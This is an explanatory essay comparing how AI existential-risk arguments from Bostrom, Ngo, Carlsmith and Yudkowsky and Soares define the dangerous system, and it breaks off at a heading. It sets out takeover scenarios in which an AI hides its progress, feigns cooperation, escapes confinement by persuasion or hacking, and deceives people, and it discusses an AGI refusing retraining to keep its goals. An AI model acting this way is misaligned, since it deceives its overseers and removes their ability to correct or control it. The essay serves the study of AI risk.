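# What counts as the dangerous AI system: definitions in AI risk arguments from 2014 to 2026

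## Why an argument about AI risk has to name a system

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The idea is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that it would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom (2014) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence* and remarks that most AI pioneers gave the danger no thought. Several authors have since turned the worry into an argument with stated premises. They broadly agree on how the catastrophe would unfold but disagree about which kind of AI would cause it.

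Four full statements of the argument, published between 2014 and 2025, name three kinds of system. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive domain. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which reaches human level on a wide range of tasks by generalising from other experience. Ngo expects AGI to lead to superintelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is about "APS" systems, which need to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, but must also make plans and understand what power would do for them. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute returned to superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

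### The shared skeleton

Without their details, the four formulations run like this:

1. People will build AI of a certain kind.
2. The goals of that AI will conflict with human goals.
3. That AI will gain power.
4. Humans will permanently lose control of their future.

Authors divide the steps differently. Ngo has four premises, close to the ones above, though one of his is that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. Carlsmith has six, including one about the incentives for building APS systems and another about the difficulty of building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways. He also includes an intermediate step before disaster, in which power-seeking causes more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for philosophers, also ask why anyone would deploy such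 a dangerous system. Their answers include commercial and military competition, and the chance that a system would appear safe until after its release.

Ngo's later premises depend on the first, which introduces AIs much more intelligent than humans. The later ones are about "those AIs", "those goals" and "such AIs". Carlsmith makes the dependence explicit by stating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For example, his estimate of how likely power-seeking is applies only to APS systems, in a world where people can build them and have strong reasons to. Bostrom's book has much the same structure. In Betz's argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the premises about the means to take over and the desire for resources both concern superintelligent systems. Only the premise that abilities do not determine goals covers intelligent systems in general.

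Changing the definition of the system changes what every premise claims, even if the wording stays the same. If the argument were about systems like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, the opening premise would be trivially true, since such systems exist. But AlphaGo's model of the world, as Carlsmith points out, covers only the Go board, and it could not represent what power over people would be useful for. If the argument were instead about superintelligence, it would be much easier to believe that the system could take power, but harder to be sure that anyone will build it.

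*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter on the race to build such systems, mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. A very good translation service might meet this commercial definition, but we could not infer from that what its goals were or whether it could take power from anyone.

The definition also has to stay the same from one premise to the next. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They grant that a system could be very good at finding means to any end. But they think that only a richer general intelligence would threaten humanity, and that this would include the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. A system with that ability might not keep a monstrous goal. Bales and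 colleagues are unconvinced. They note that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way, and that if humans can combine general intelligence with dangerous goals, AI systems might too. It is still fair to check, for any version of the argument, whether the system that people will build in the opening premise has the same abilities as the system that takes over at the end.

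An author can move from one kind of system to another by stating an extra premise that justifies the move. The philosopher David Chalmers did this in a 2010 argument about runaway progress. He used "AI" for human-level systems, "AI+" for systems that surpass most humans and "AI++" for systems far above human level, and defended each transition separately.

### Five ways in which definitions differ

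Definitions of the dangerous system differ in their threshold, the level of ability at which a system begins to count as dangerous. The same warning about AI can therefore mean different things under different definitions. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "superhuman AI" for systems that may be only mildly smarter than the top humans and "superintelligent AI" for systems that vastly outstrip them.

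Breadth is separate from skill at any one task. A sat-nav finds routes faster than any taxi driver, but it can't change a tyre or calm an angry passenger. Some definitions require skill at a handful of tasks, others at nearly everything. Carlsmith warns that the common contrast between "general" and "narrow" AI too easily confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. A quick apprentice, for example, can learn tasks that a master carpenter can already perform.

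Definitions also differ in their comparison class, meaning those whom the system must outperform. This could be a typical human, the best humans, or humanity acting together. A system that outperforms every individual could still lose to a group. Good's machine of 1965 had to surpass "any man however clever", which sets a very high bar for comparison with individuals but leaves open how the machine would fare against a government or a research community.

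Some definitions include agency, and others leave it to a later premise. Agency here means, roughly, pursuing objectives using a model of the world. Carlsmith excludes a program that writes a good business plan on request, unless it chooses what to write in order to advance its own objectives. The distinction matters to him because of the kind of harm an agent could do. Radioactive contamination spreads and is hard to remove, but a capable agent might also actively resist attempts to remove it.

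Finally, arguments about AI risk differ in how many systems they involve. Bales and colleagues distinguish "supercapability", where AI gains power because it is so good at useful tasks, from "supernumerosity", where it gains power because copying software is cheap and there are soon a great many capable systems, which might cooperate. An argument about a single brilliant machine does not automatically apply to a million competent ones. The boundary between one system and many is not always clear, since Carlsmith allows one system to consist of many smaller systems working together.

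Ordinary usage mixes these respects up. Carlsmith notes that some people use "human-level AI" to mean a single system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human. Others mean a single system that can do whatever a given human can do, whether that human is average or the best. Others mean a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. So two people could agree that human-level AI is ten years away but expect different things.

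### From goals to power, and from power to catastrophe

Arguments that go from "its goals will conflict with ours" to "it will gain power" usually rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. Someone who wants to go to medical school and someone who wants to buy a yacht both need money, and both need to stay alive. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea from earlier work by Stephen Omohundro and listed five things that would be useful for a wide range of goals: continued existence, protection of one's goals against change, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

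In one of Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, a machine cares only about calculating the digits of pi. It has no hostility toward humans, but it can always use more computers, and humans are made of usable matter and could switch it off. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, might keep acquiring resources to recheck the count if it had no better use for them. The companion claim, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Together the two claims are meant to show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

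Bostrom limited the instrumental convergence thesis in ways that summaries tend to omit. The thesis covers what an agent would have reason to pursue, but not how the agent would pursue it. It is weaker for agents that lack the technology to turn raw resources into anything useful. Bostrom also wrote that when several powerful agents face one another, strategic considerations complicate these reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib objects that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals, and Ben Goertzel objects that what matters is the goals future systems will actually have, not what is true of most possible goals.

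Instrumental convergence also depends on how the system is defined. An agent has to notice that power would help it before it seeks power for that reason, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to notice this more reliably. An author writing about a superintelligence can more or less assume that it will notice, but an author writing about a weaker system has to argue for this separately or include it in the definition.

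In 2014, Bostrom's answer to how much power would be enough was a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's reading group on his book quoted in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". One member, Joshua Fox, gave the example of the Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men twice brought down large empires. Others replied that imported disease and local rebels were responsible for much of that success. Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could also find allies among quarrelling humans. Fox's other example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. Another member objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory and most of its factories.

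The dispute is hard to settle partly because the advantage depends on the opposition as well as on the system. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination can be much harder to achieve than destruction. Not every formulation requires a single winner. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on one actor dominating the world, and counts the power-seeking of many systems together.

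The predicted outcome is existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose control over their future but may stay alive. Carlsmith does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power, so he states as a separate premise that this kind of disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction. The difference affects which system an argument should name, because killing everyone may require different abilities from taking control of everyone.

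### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A threshold in the argument can be a necessary condition for danger, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without it, or a sufficient condition, meaning that it is enough to make the catastrophe possible once the other premises hold. For example, oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but most rooms contain oxygen and never burn. Throwing a lit petrol bomb through the window is sufficient to start a fire, though most house fires have other causes.

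Carlsmith says that his threshold is closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one. He set it low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate, and he doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient. Yudkowsky and Soares use a threshold closer to a sufficient condition. They describe superintelligence as "plausibly overkill", since an AI would not need to be that smart to cause human extinction.

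A threshold can be a necessary or a sufficient condition for danger, and the two support different conclusions. If it is necessary, a system below it is not dangerous by the route in question, and a system above it may or may not be. If it is sufficient, a system above it could carry out the takeover, but a system below it may still be dangerous. Someone who is reassured to learn that superintelligence is still decades away has treated a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what will happen before the first superhuman system among the questions the book leaves open. Because the book's threshold is so high, that question covers every weaker system that people build before reaching it.

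## Bostrom in 2014: a mind far beyond humans in almost every domain

The dangerous system in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a superintelligence. By his tentative definition, such a mind "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom adds the name of the field when a system excels in just one. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might be hopeless at everything else.

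Thirty pages later, Bostrom gives a second definition, which requires an intellect to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very broad fields of thought. This version compares the system with the best minds instead of humans in general, and requires it to excel in many broad domains instead of virtually all. Bostrom admits that this is still vague, as Wilks (2019) noted in a lecture on the dangers of AI. Wilks added that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten humans in narrow ones such as arithmetic.

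Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) defines superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does. A superintelligence must beat all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or at least perform perfectly where nobody could do better. For example, it could not beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, but it would never make a mistake.

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. Besides AI, he considers copying human brains into software, enhancing biological brains, connecting brains to computers, and improving networks and organisations as routes to superintelligence. The definition also doesn't specify goals or require good judgement. A huge, well-coordinated organisation could be superintelligent and still neglect some existential risk and collapse. Because the definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would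 be dangerous, Bostrom has to argue for the danger separately.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom describes three ways an intellect could be far ahead of ours. The first is speed. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", by several orders of magnitude. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to take several hours to fall.

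A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system. Companies, academic fields and humanity as a whole count as existing systems, so a 50% increase in the world's population would not be nearly enough to create one. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once.

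More geniuses might not mean proportionately more discoveries. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a discussion in Katja Grace's reading group, Phil Goetz said he had counted significant advances from four lists. By his count, advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. Goetz blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can't read or even notice most of what others publish. Others thought earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Both explanations suggest that MegaEarth would achieve less than its population implies.

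Bostrom's third form, a quality superintelligence, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Its thinking would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Elephant brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, so Bostrom attributes much of our advantage to the way our brains work. People with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects, and Bostrom suggests that we may all similarly lack talents that some other mind could have. A better mind might be the only way to solve some problems. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*.

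Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, speed and quality superintelligences have to outperform an individual human mind, but a collective superintelligence has to outperform humanity's existing institutions. He thinks the differences between the forms matter little in the long run, because any of the three could develop the technology to create the others. He calls this having the same "indirect reach". Present-day humanity also has this reach if we can eventually build a superintelligence, but we would take much longer.

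### The six superpowers

We can't judge what a superintelligence could do to us from a general score alone. Bostrom writes that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could achieve, because it might only have tricks for passing IQ tests. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks, much as Carlsmith later did, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them.

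For three of the tasks, Bostrom compares the system with particular opponents or targets. Strategising means planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition, so the system must be much better at it than its rivals. Social manipulation means understanding and persuading people, and a system with this superpower might talk its keepers into letting it out of a secure computer, or persuade a government to adopt a policy. Hacking means finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and a system far better at it than security experts could steal money or take over military robots.

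The test for the other three superpowers is much stricter. A system has one of them only if its abilities "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". Intelligence amplification is a system's skill at improving AI systems, including itself. Technology research is skill at designing new technologies such as weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft. Economic productivity is skill at intellectual work that generates wealth, which could buy influence and hardware. An AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic superpower, since the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger. The reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 8* (2014) applies this test to all six superpowers, but Bostrom's book states it only for these three.

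Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. This clearly follows for technology research, because two systems can't each be better than the rest of the world combined. It is less clear for social manipulation, since two systems could both be far more persuasive than the people they are trying to persuade.

An AI could outperform every individual human and still fail the stricter test. Suppose an AI could design drugs ten times as well as the best chemist alive. The world's pharmaceutical companies employ many thousands of chemists, who together might still design more and better drugs than the AI. Yet Bostrom writes that a "full-blown" superintelligence would have all six superpowers, which does not follow from his definition of superintelligence alone.

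Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom distinguishes levels of intelligence more carefully. The "human baseline" is the ability of a representative adult with access to modern information and tools. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual ability of humanity. A "strong superintelligence" is vastly above the civilization baseline. In his takeover scenario, the AI is a strong superintelligence when it takes over the world.

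### From seed AI to takeover

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins when researchers build a much weaker system, a "seed AI", which can improve its own intelligence but at first depends on programmers for most of the work. It might be good at mathematics, programming and computer science research but lack many skills that come naturally to humans. It must be easy to improve and good at making AI more intelligent.

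At some point the seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement then makes it better at finding the next one, and its abilities rise rapidly in an intelligence explosion. It acquires the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is strongly superintelligent, though it has not yet moved openly against anyone.

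The AI then prepares in secret, perhaps hiding its progress from the programmers and pretending to cooperate. If they have confined it to an isolated computer, it might escape by persuasion or hacking. It could earn or steal money to buy computing power, and use robots or human accomplices to act in the physical world. Once it is strong enough to stop hiding, it might kill all humans with weapons it has already designed and spread. Or it might ignore us and cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, destroying our habitat.

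Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky in which an AI emails DNA designs to a commercial laboratory, deceives someone into mixing the products, and so obtains primitive molecular machines that build better ones. The AI needs the technology research superpower to design the molecules and improve the machines. But Bostrom points out that the other steps need only human intelligence, since people find gullible strangers on the internet every day and a human thought of the whole plan.

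If the scenario is right, an AI that is strong mainly at AI research could start the process that ends in catastrophe. It would not yet meet Bostrom's definition, but it might be the last system humans could stop.

A system could also start with a superpower other than AI research. One with the strategising superpower, for example, might arrange for human researchers to concentrate on improving it. Bostrom also imagines an AI that excels only at designing molecular machines, but he suspects it would need much broader abilities to understand what its users wanted, deal with unexpected failures and obtain materials. He thinks a machine with any one of the superpowers would probably be as hard to build as one with general human-level intelligence.

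### The climb from human level

Since Bostrom's dangerous system is so far above humans, he has to show that AI would not stop at around our level. He expresses the speed of the climb as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. This effort can come from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system begins to contribute more of this effort than everyone else combined. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement.

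In the simplest case, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and all the effort comes from the AI and equals its intelligence, *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially.

Growth is faster if each improvement makes the next one easier. If recalcitrance is 1/*I* and humans contribute a constant effort, *c*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI* while the AI contributes almost nothing. Bostrom chooses *c* so that intelligence doubles every 18 months in that phase. When the AI contributes as well, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months. Bostrom offers these equations only as illustrations, and notes that the system would run into physical limits before then.

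The equations show what would happen if recalcitrance were low, but not whether it would be. Bostrom gives more concrete reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once a system reached human level, its owners could buy far more hardware for it. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at computer speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to humans but would be tiny on a scale of all possible minds. An AI might therefore pass from one level to the other very quickly.

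Bostrom concludes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence is more likely to take minutes to a few years than decades or centuries, though he does not rule out the slower pace. Grace set out his reasoning step by step in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and wrote that she didn't think it held.

### A lead over every rival

Bostrom thinks that a system with even modest abilities could eventually colonise much of the accessible universe if it faced no intelligent opposition. Present-day humanity could do so if it were united, patient and careful about existential risks, since it could develop whatever else it needed. Humans with stone axes may already have been capable enough. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with equally capable rivals might achieve much less than a weaker system with no rivals.

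To estimate how far ahead the first project would be, Bostrom looks at twentieth-century technology races between states. The gap between the first country and the second was about one month for human spaceflight, four years for the atomic bomb, and five years for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. If an AI could go from human level to strong superintelligence in a few days, the leading project would almost certainly finish that transition before any other project started it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

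If the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence takes an intermediate length of time, the outcome depends on when progress accelerates. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month lead, it would finish three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover. He thinks this would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. But if two superintelligences arrived at about the same time, both could meet his definition without either being able to dominate the world.

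### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Bostrom's main evidence that greater intelligence brings power is the history of our species. Human brains have only slightly more faculties than the brains of other animals, but the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, thinks this example is too selective, because brains had grown much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks whether it might instead compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse. Elephants are presumably much cleverer than mice, but they have not taken control of them.

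MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than the book makes. Davis describes a superintelligence with "virtual omnipotence" that could easily outwit eight billion people, but Bostrom never writes that intelligence could make a system omnipotent. In a note, Bostrom also accepts that a superintelligence's advantage in technology research may depend on access to laboratory equipment. This makes his claim more modest but does not answer the question about elephants.

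A better answer is that Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance rather than by brain size or complexity. A superintelligence would by definition greatly outperform us at designing weapons and planning campaigns, whereas elephants don't greatly outperform mice at either. But Davis could still ask how much power the extra performance would bring. Even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a competent opponent. Politics and war leave much more room for improvement, though nobody knows how much.

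A member of the reading group raised a related doubt in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom writes that greater intelligence lets humans pass on culture more efficiently, but the member suggested that our power might come from specific abilities to store and share knowledge rather than from general intelligence. Another member thought that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet, but a third pointed out that those humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

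An AI could be powerful on either view. It could read most of what humans have written, and its copies could share what they learned. But if knowledge matters more than general intelligence, a system well below Bostrom's threshold might have much the same advantage.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) objects to the way Bostrom uses the word "intelligence". In the definition of superintelligence, according to Fodor, it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. In the equations about the climb, it is a single measurable quantity. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Fodor rates how likely four important outcomes would be under each meaning:

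| Meaning of "intelligence" | Rapid climb | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | No change to goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at human tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| A single quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

No single meaning makes all four outcomes likely. Fodor admits that the ratings are vague and subjective but considers the problem fatal to Bostrom's argument.

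Fodor objects to the rapid climb on the grounds that humans have many different abilities, and improving one need not improve the others. Someone who is good at designing chess programs may not be good at chess. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no single quantity *I* to put into Bostrom's equation.

One commenter replied that several abilities could reinforce one another. If *x* is skill at programming, *y* is skill at designing experiments, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other, then d*x*/d*t* = *ay* and d*y*/d*t* = *bx*, where *a* and *b* are positive. Both skills eventually grow exponentially at a rate of √(*ab*), and no one has to combine them into a single score. Fodor answered that Bostrom does not make this argument, and that some abilities might hold others back.

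Another commenter argued that an AI better than humans at every cognitive task would also be better at improving every ability. Fodor agreed that it would be better at designing AI, but not that its growth would therefore be exponential. Fodor's objection gives us reason to doubt that AI would improve rapidly, but much less reason to think that it would stay near human level.

Fodor's argument about goals is close to the one Müller and Cannon published in 2021. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent could ponder moral dilemmas, write poetry and examine its own desires, all with great skill, and still care only about paperclips. Commenters pointed to high-functioning sociopaths, who can be good at almost everything people do but lack ordinary inhibitions. One suggested that a paperclip maximiser could answer moral questions by simulating several clever humans and reporting what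 they said. Fodor replied that the simulated humans would be separate agents, who might not share the AI's goals.

Bostrom tells readers which meaning of intelligence he is using when he introduces the orthogonality thesis. It remains unclear whether a thesis about skilled planners also holds for systems that surpass humans in virtually all domains. It could hold if surpassing us at moral reflection means giving better answers to moral questions, because a system might give excellent answers without caring about them. If it also means acting on those answers, the thesis is harder to defend. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning even if it lacked whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully. Such an agent would be deficient in one domain but could still meet his definition, which requires superiority only in virtually all domains.

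Fodor also concedes that a reflective AI might end up with goals that conflict with human values, though not absurdly narrow ones. This is enough for Bostrom's argument, because paperclips are only an example. One commenter imagined an AI that harvests all the sun's energy to learn about the mysteries of the universe. That goal is much easier to respect than making paperclips, but it would still leave humans without the sun's energy.

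## Ngo in 2020: human-level AI that generalises to new tasks

Richard Ngo wrote *AGI safety from first principles* because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. He thought the early ones were less relevant now that most AI was built with machine learning, and the recent ones were short and scattered. He calls his version the "second species" argument. Humans control the world because our intelligence lets us run complex societies and use advanced technology. If we build agents that are better than us at this, and they don't want to obey us, we might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

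Ngo claims that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans, which Ngo equates with superintelligence.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that they aim at outcomes we would not want and compete with what we do want.
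4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo needs AGI to explain how the first of these premises could come true, though the premises themselves don't mention it. His route to superintelligence begins with a system that already has roughly the breadth of a human, whereas Bostrom's could begin with a seed AI that was good at AI research and not much else.

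### Two ways to make a capable AI

Ngo starts by defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, a definition he credits to the AI researcher Shane Legg. A reader pointed out that Legg had written about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Ngo replied that an "environment" in Legg's technical sense already includes the goal and even the agent's body, so "task" is a fair translation. He added "cognitive" to avoid counting physical strength as intelligence.

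Both wordings define intelligence by results. The reader thought this could go wrong where an agent earns trust by proving that it is dim, and so does better than a cleverer rival. Under a definition based on results, the dim agent might have to count as more intelligent. Ngo agreed that a definition based on mental processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful, but he didn't have one. In March 2022 he told Daniel Filan, in the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that general intelligence was a "pre-paradigmatic concept". We know its rough shape but not how it works, much as people at the start of the industrial revolution used energy without knowing precisely what it was.

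Ngo adds to Legg's account a distinction between two ways of becoming good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, but only once someone has designed a device for each use, such as a kettle or a tram. The programs that played Go and StarCraft at a high level were developed this way, and needed a great deal of practice at the particular game.

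In the generalisation-based approach, a system can understand a new task with little or no training on it, because it reuses what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text. Without further training, it beat the previous best results on several other language tasks. Humans also reuse abilities in this way. Evolution and childhood prepared us for finding food and getting on with relatives, and we use the same abilities to do accounts.

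Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundaries between tasks are somewhat arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself and then faced opponents with other styles of play. We could call that one task, or two tasks with a very small amount of generalisation from the first to the second.

### The chief executive

In 2020 Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. He thought it might also automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, if someone could gather the right data.

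Ngo doubts that training an AI system directly on the job would work for a chief executive. The job includes setting strategy, hiring people and writing speeches, and doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, culture, competitors and government, and on how these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate all that the way a computer simulates a game of Go. Developers also can't learn much from real chief executives, because there are too few of them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, often needed billions of steps even for much simpler tasks.

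Ngo would therefore train the AI on other tasks, such as following instructions in a simulated world, where it might pick up planning and learning skills that it could quickly adapt to a real company. He admits that a "herculean" effort might train an AI executive directly, but expects generalisation to produce one sooner. Eric Drexler, whose work Ngo cites, expects the task-based approach to reach superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks.

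Ngo's report defines an AGI as a system that generalises well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including abstract ones with little data, such as running a company. A huge collection of specialist programs, however good each one is, does not meet this definition if nobody could have trained a specialist for those low-data tasks.

One possible obstacle is that general intelligence might need some special feature of human history or human brains. Some researchers suggest that our ancestors needed a social arms race, in which each generation had to outwit cleverer companions. Ngo answers that developers could recreate most such conditions in training. He also thinks the brain is too messy for intelligence to depend on delicate quantum effects.

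### Superintelligence as the later stage

Ngo quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and makes the vague phrase "greatly exceed" more precise. A system greatly exceeds human performance if it does better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI.

The new wording sets a much higher standard than Bostrom's definition, which compares the system with humans or with the best human minds. Ngo's superintelligence has to outperform all of humanity's institutions at once, working together better than they ever have. Real institutions don't coordinate that well, so a system could fall short of Ngo's standard and still be too capable for us to control.

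Ngo argues that an AI could meet this definition because human brains are limited in ways that AIs need not be. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and Ngo suggests that an AGI might do years or decades of human thinking in minutes or hours. That is a weaker claim than saying thinking would speed up by the same factor, which we can't assume and which would reduce a year's thought to about eight seconds. A neural network could also be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. And evolution has had little time to make us good at mathematics, so there should be easy improvements left to find.

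### Three routes from AGI to superintelligence

Ngo expects more computing power, better algorithms and better data to keep driving AI progress. He adds three causes that should matter much more once AIs are about as capable as people.

The simplest is copying. A copy of an AGI has all the skills and knowledge of the original, and running it should take far less compute than training the original did, since training usually involves running many copies at very high speed. Copying alone only lets a developer do more of the same work. To do harder work, the copies have to split a difficult problem into easier parts, as a team of engineers does when designing a bridge.

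AGIs could also learn from one another. Ngo calls this ability cultural learning and credits it with the rise of human civilisation over the last ten thousand years. He sees little reason to think humans have reached the peak of this ability. AGIs might be as far ahead of us at learning from others as we are ahead of chimpanzees, or further.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later discussion, Ngo describes a counter-argument he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulated knowledge, so the first species to develop one could gain a lot. AIs learn from human language from the beginning, so later systems can't make the same gain again. This seems right about learning from what humans have already written, but it applies less to a million AIs making discoveries and passing them on to each other within seconds.

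Finally, AGIs could improve the training of their successors, which could then improve the training of theirs. Ngo thinks an AGI would do better to design a new architecture or training method and then train much more than to edit its own network directly, because neural networks get nearly all their ability from training. He compares direct editing to using brain surgery to make someone cleverer, though with far more precise tools. Earlier writers often imagined a single machine rewriting its own source code, which Ngo thinks is the wrong picture for neural networks. He sees no real difference between an AI that improves itself and one that builds a similar successor, and he doesn't require humans to be completely out of the process.

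In Ngo's account, an AGI might think of a better design in an afternoon and then wait months for enough computing power to train it. It would also need to be sure that its goals would survive the retraining. Ngo argues that this would require solving many of the problems that safety researchers are working on now, which gives the rest of the world a better chance of solving them first.

One commenter found this reasoning odd, because an AGI's wish to solve a problem doesn't make the problem easier for humans. Ngo's point is about delay, and it applies only to an AGI that cares about keeping its goals and can refuse to be retrained. A company that ordered the retraining anyway would remove the delay.

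### Why a collective

Because copies are so easy to make and so useful, Ngo expects that superintelligence will by default take the form of a "collective AGI", a large group of AGIs working together. He accepts that a single AGI could in principle be superintelligent too. The distinction between the two is not always sharp, since a single AGI might consist of several modules that are each quite intelligent, but he thinks one system is unlikely to contain hundreds of generally intelligent modules.

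In the interview with Filan, Ngo said that developers get good results by training one network as a whole, so that its parts learn to work together, and that this favours building a single system. But once they have that system, he said, the obvious next step is to copy it. He suggested imagining 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, with their computers, running a thousand times faster. They would find it hard to do physical experiments, but they could do a thousand years of thinking within a year.

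Bostrom had already described collective superintelligence, but in his takeover scenario a single AI becomes far more capable than everyone else and then acts. Ngo's version requires less capability from any single system. His definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how many human-level copies it would take to overpower humanity, because that depends on what the group can do.

### What the argument now has to show

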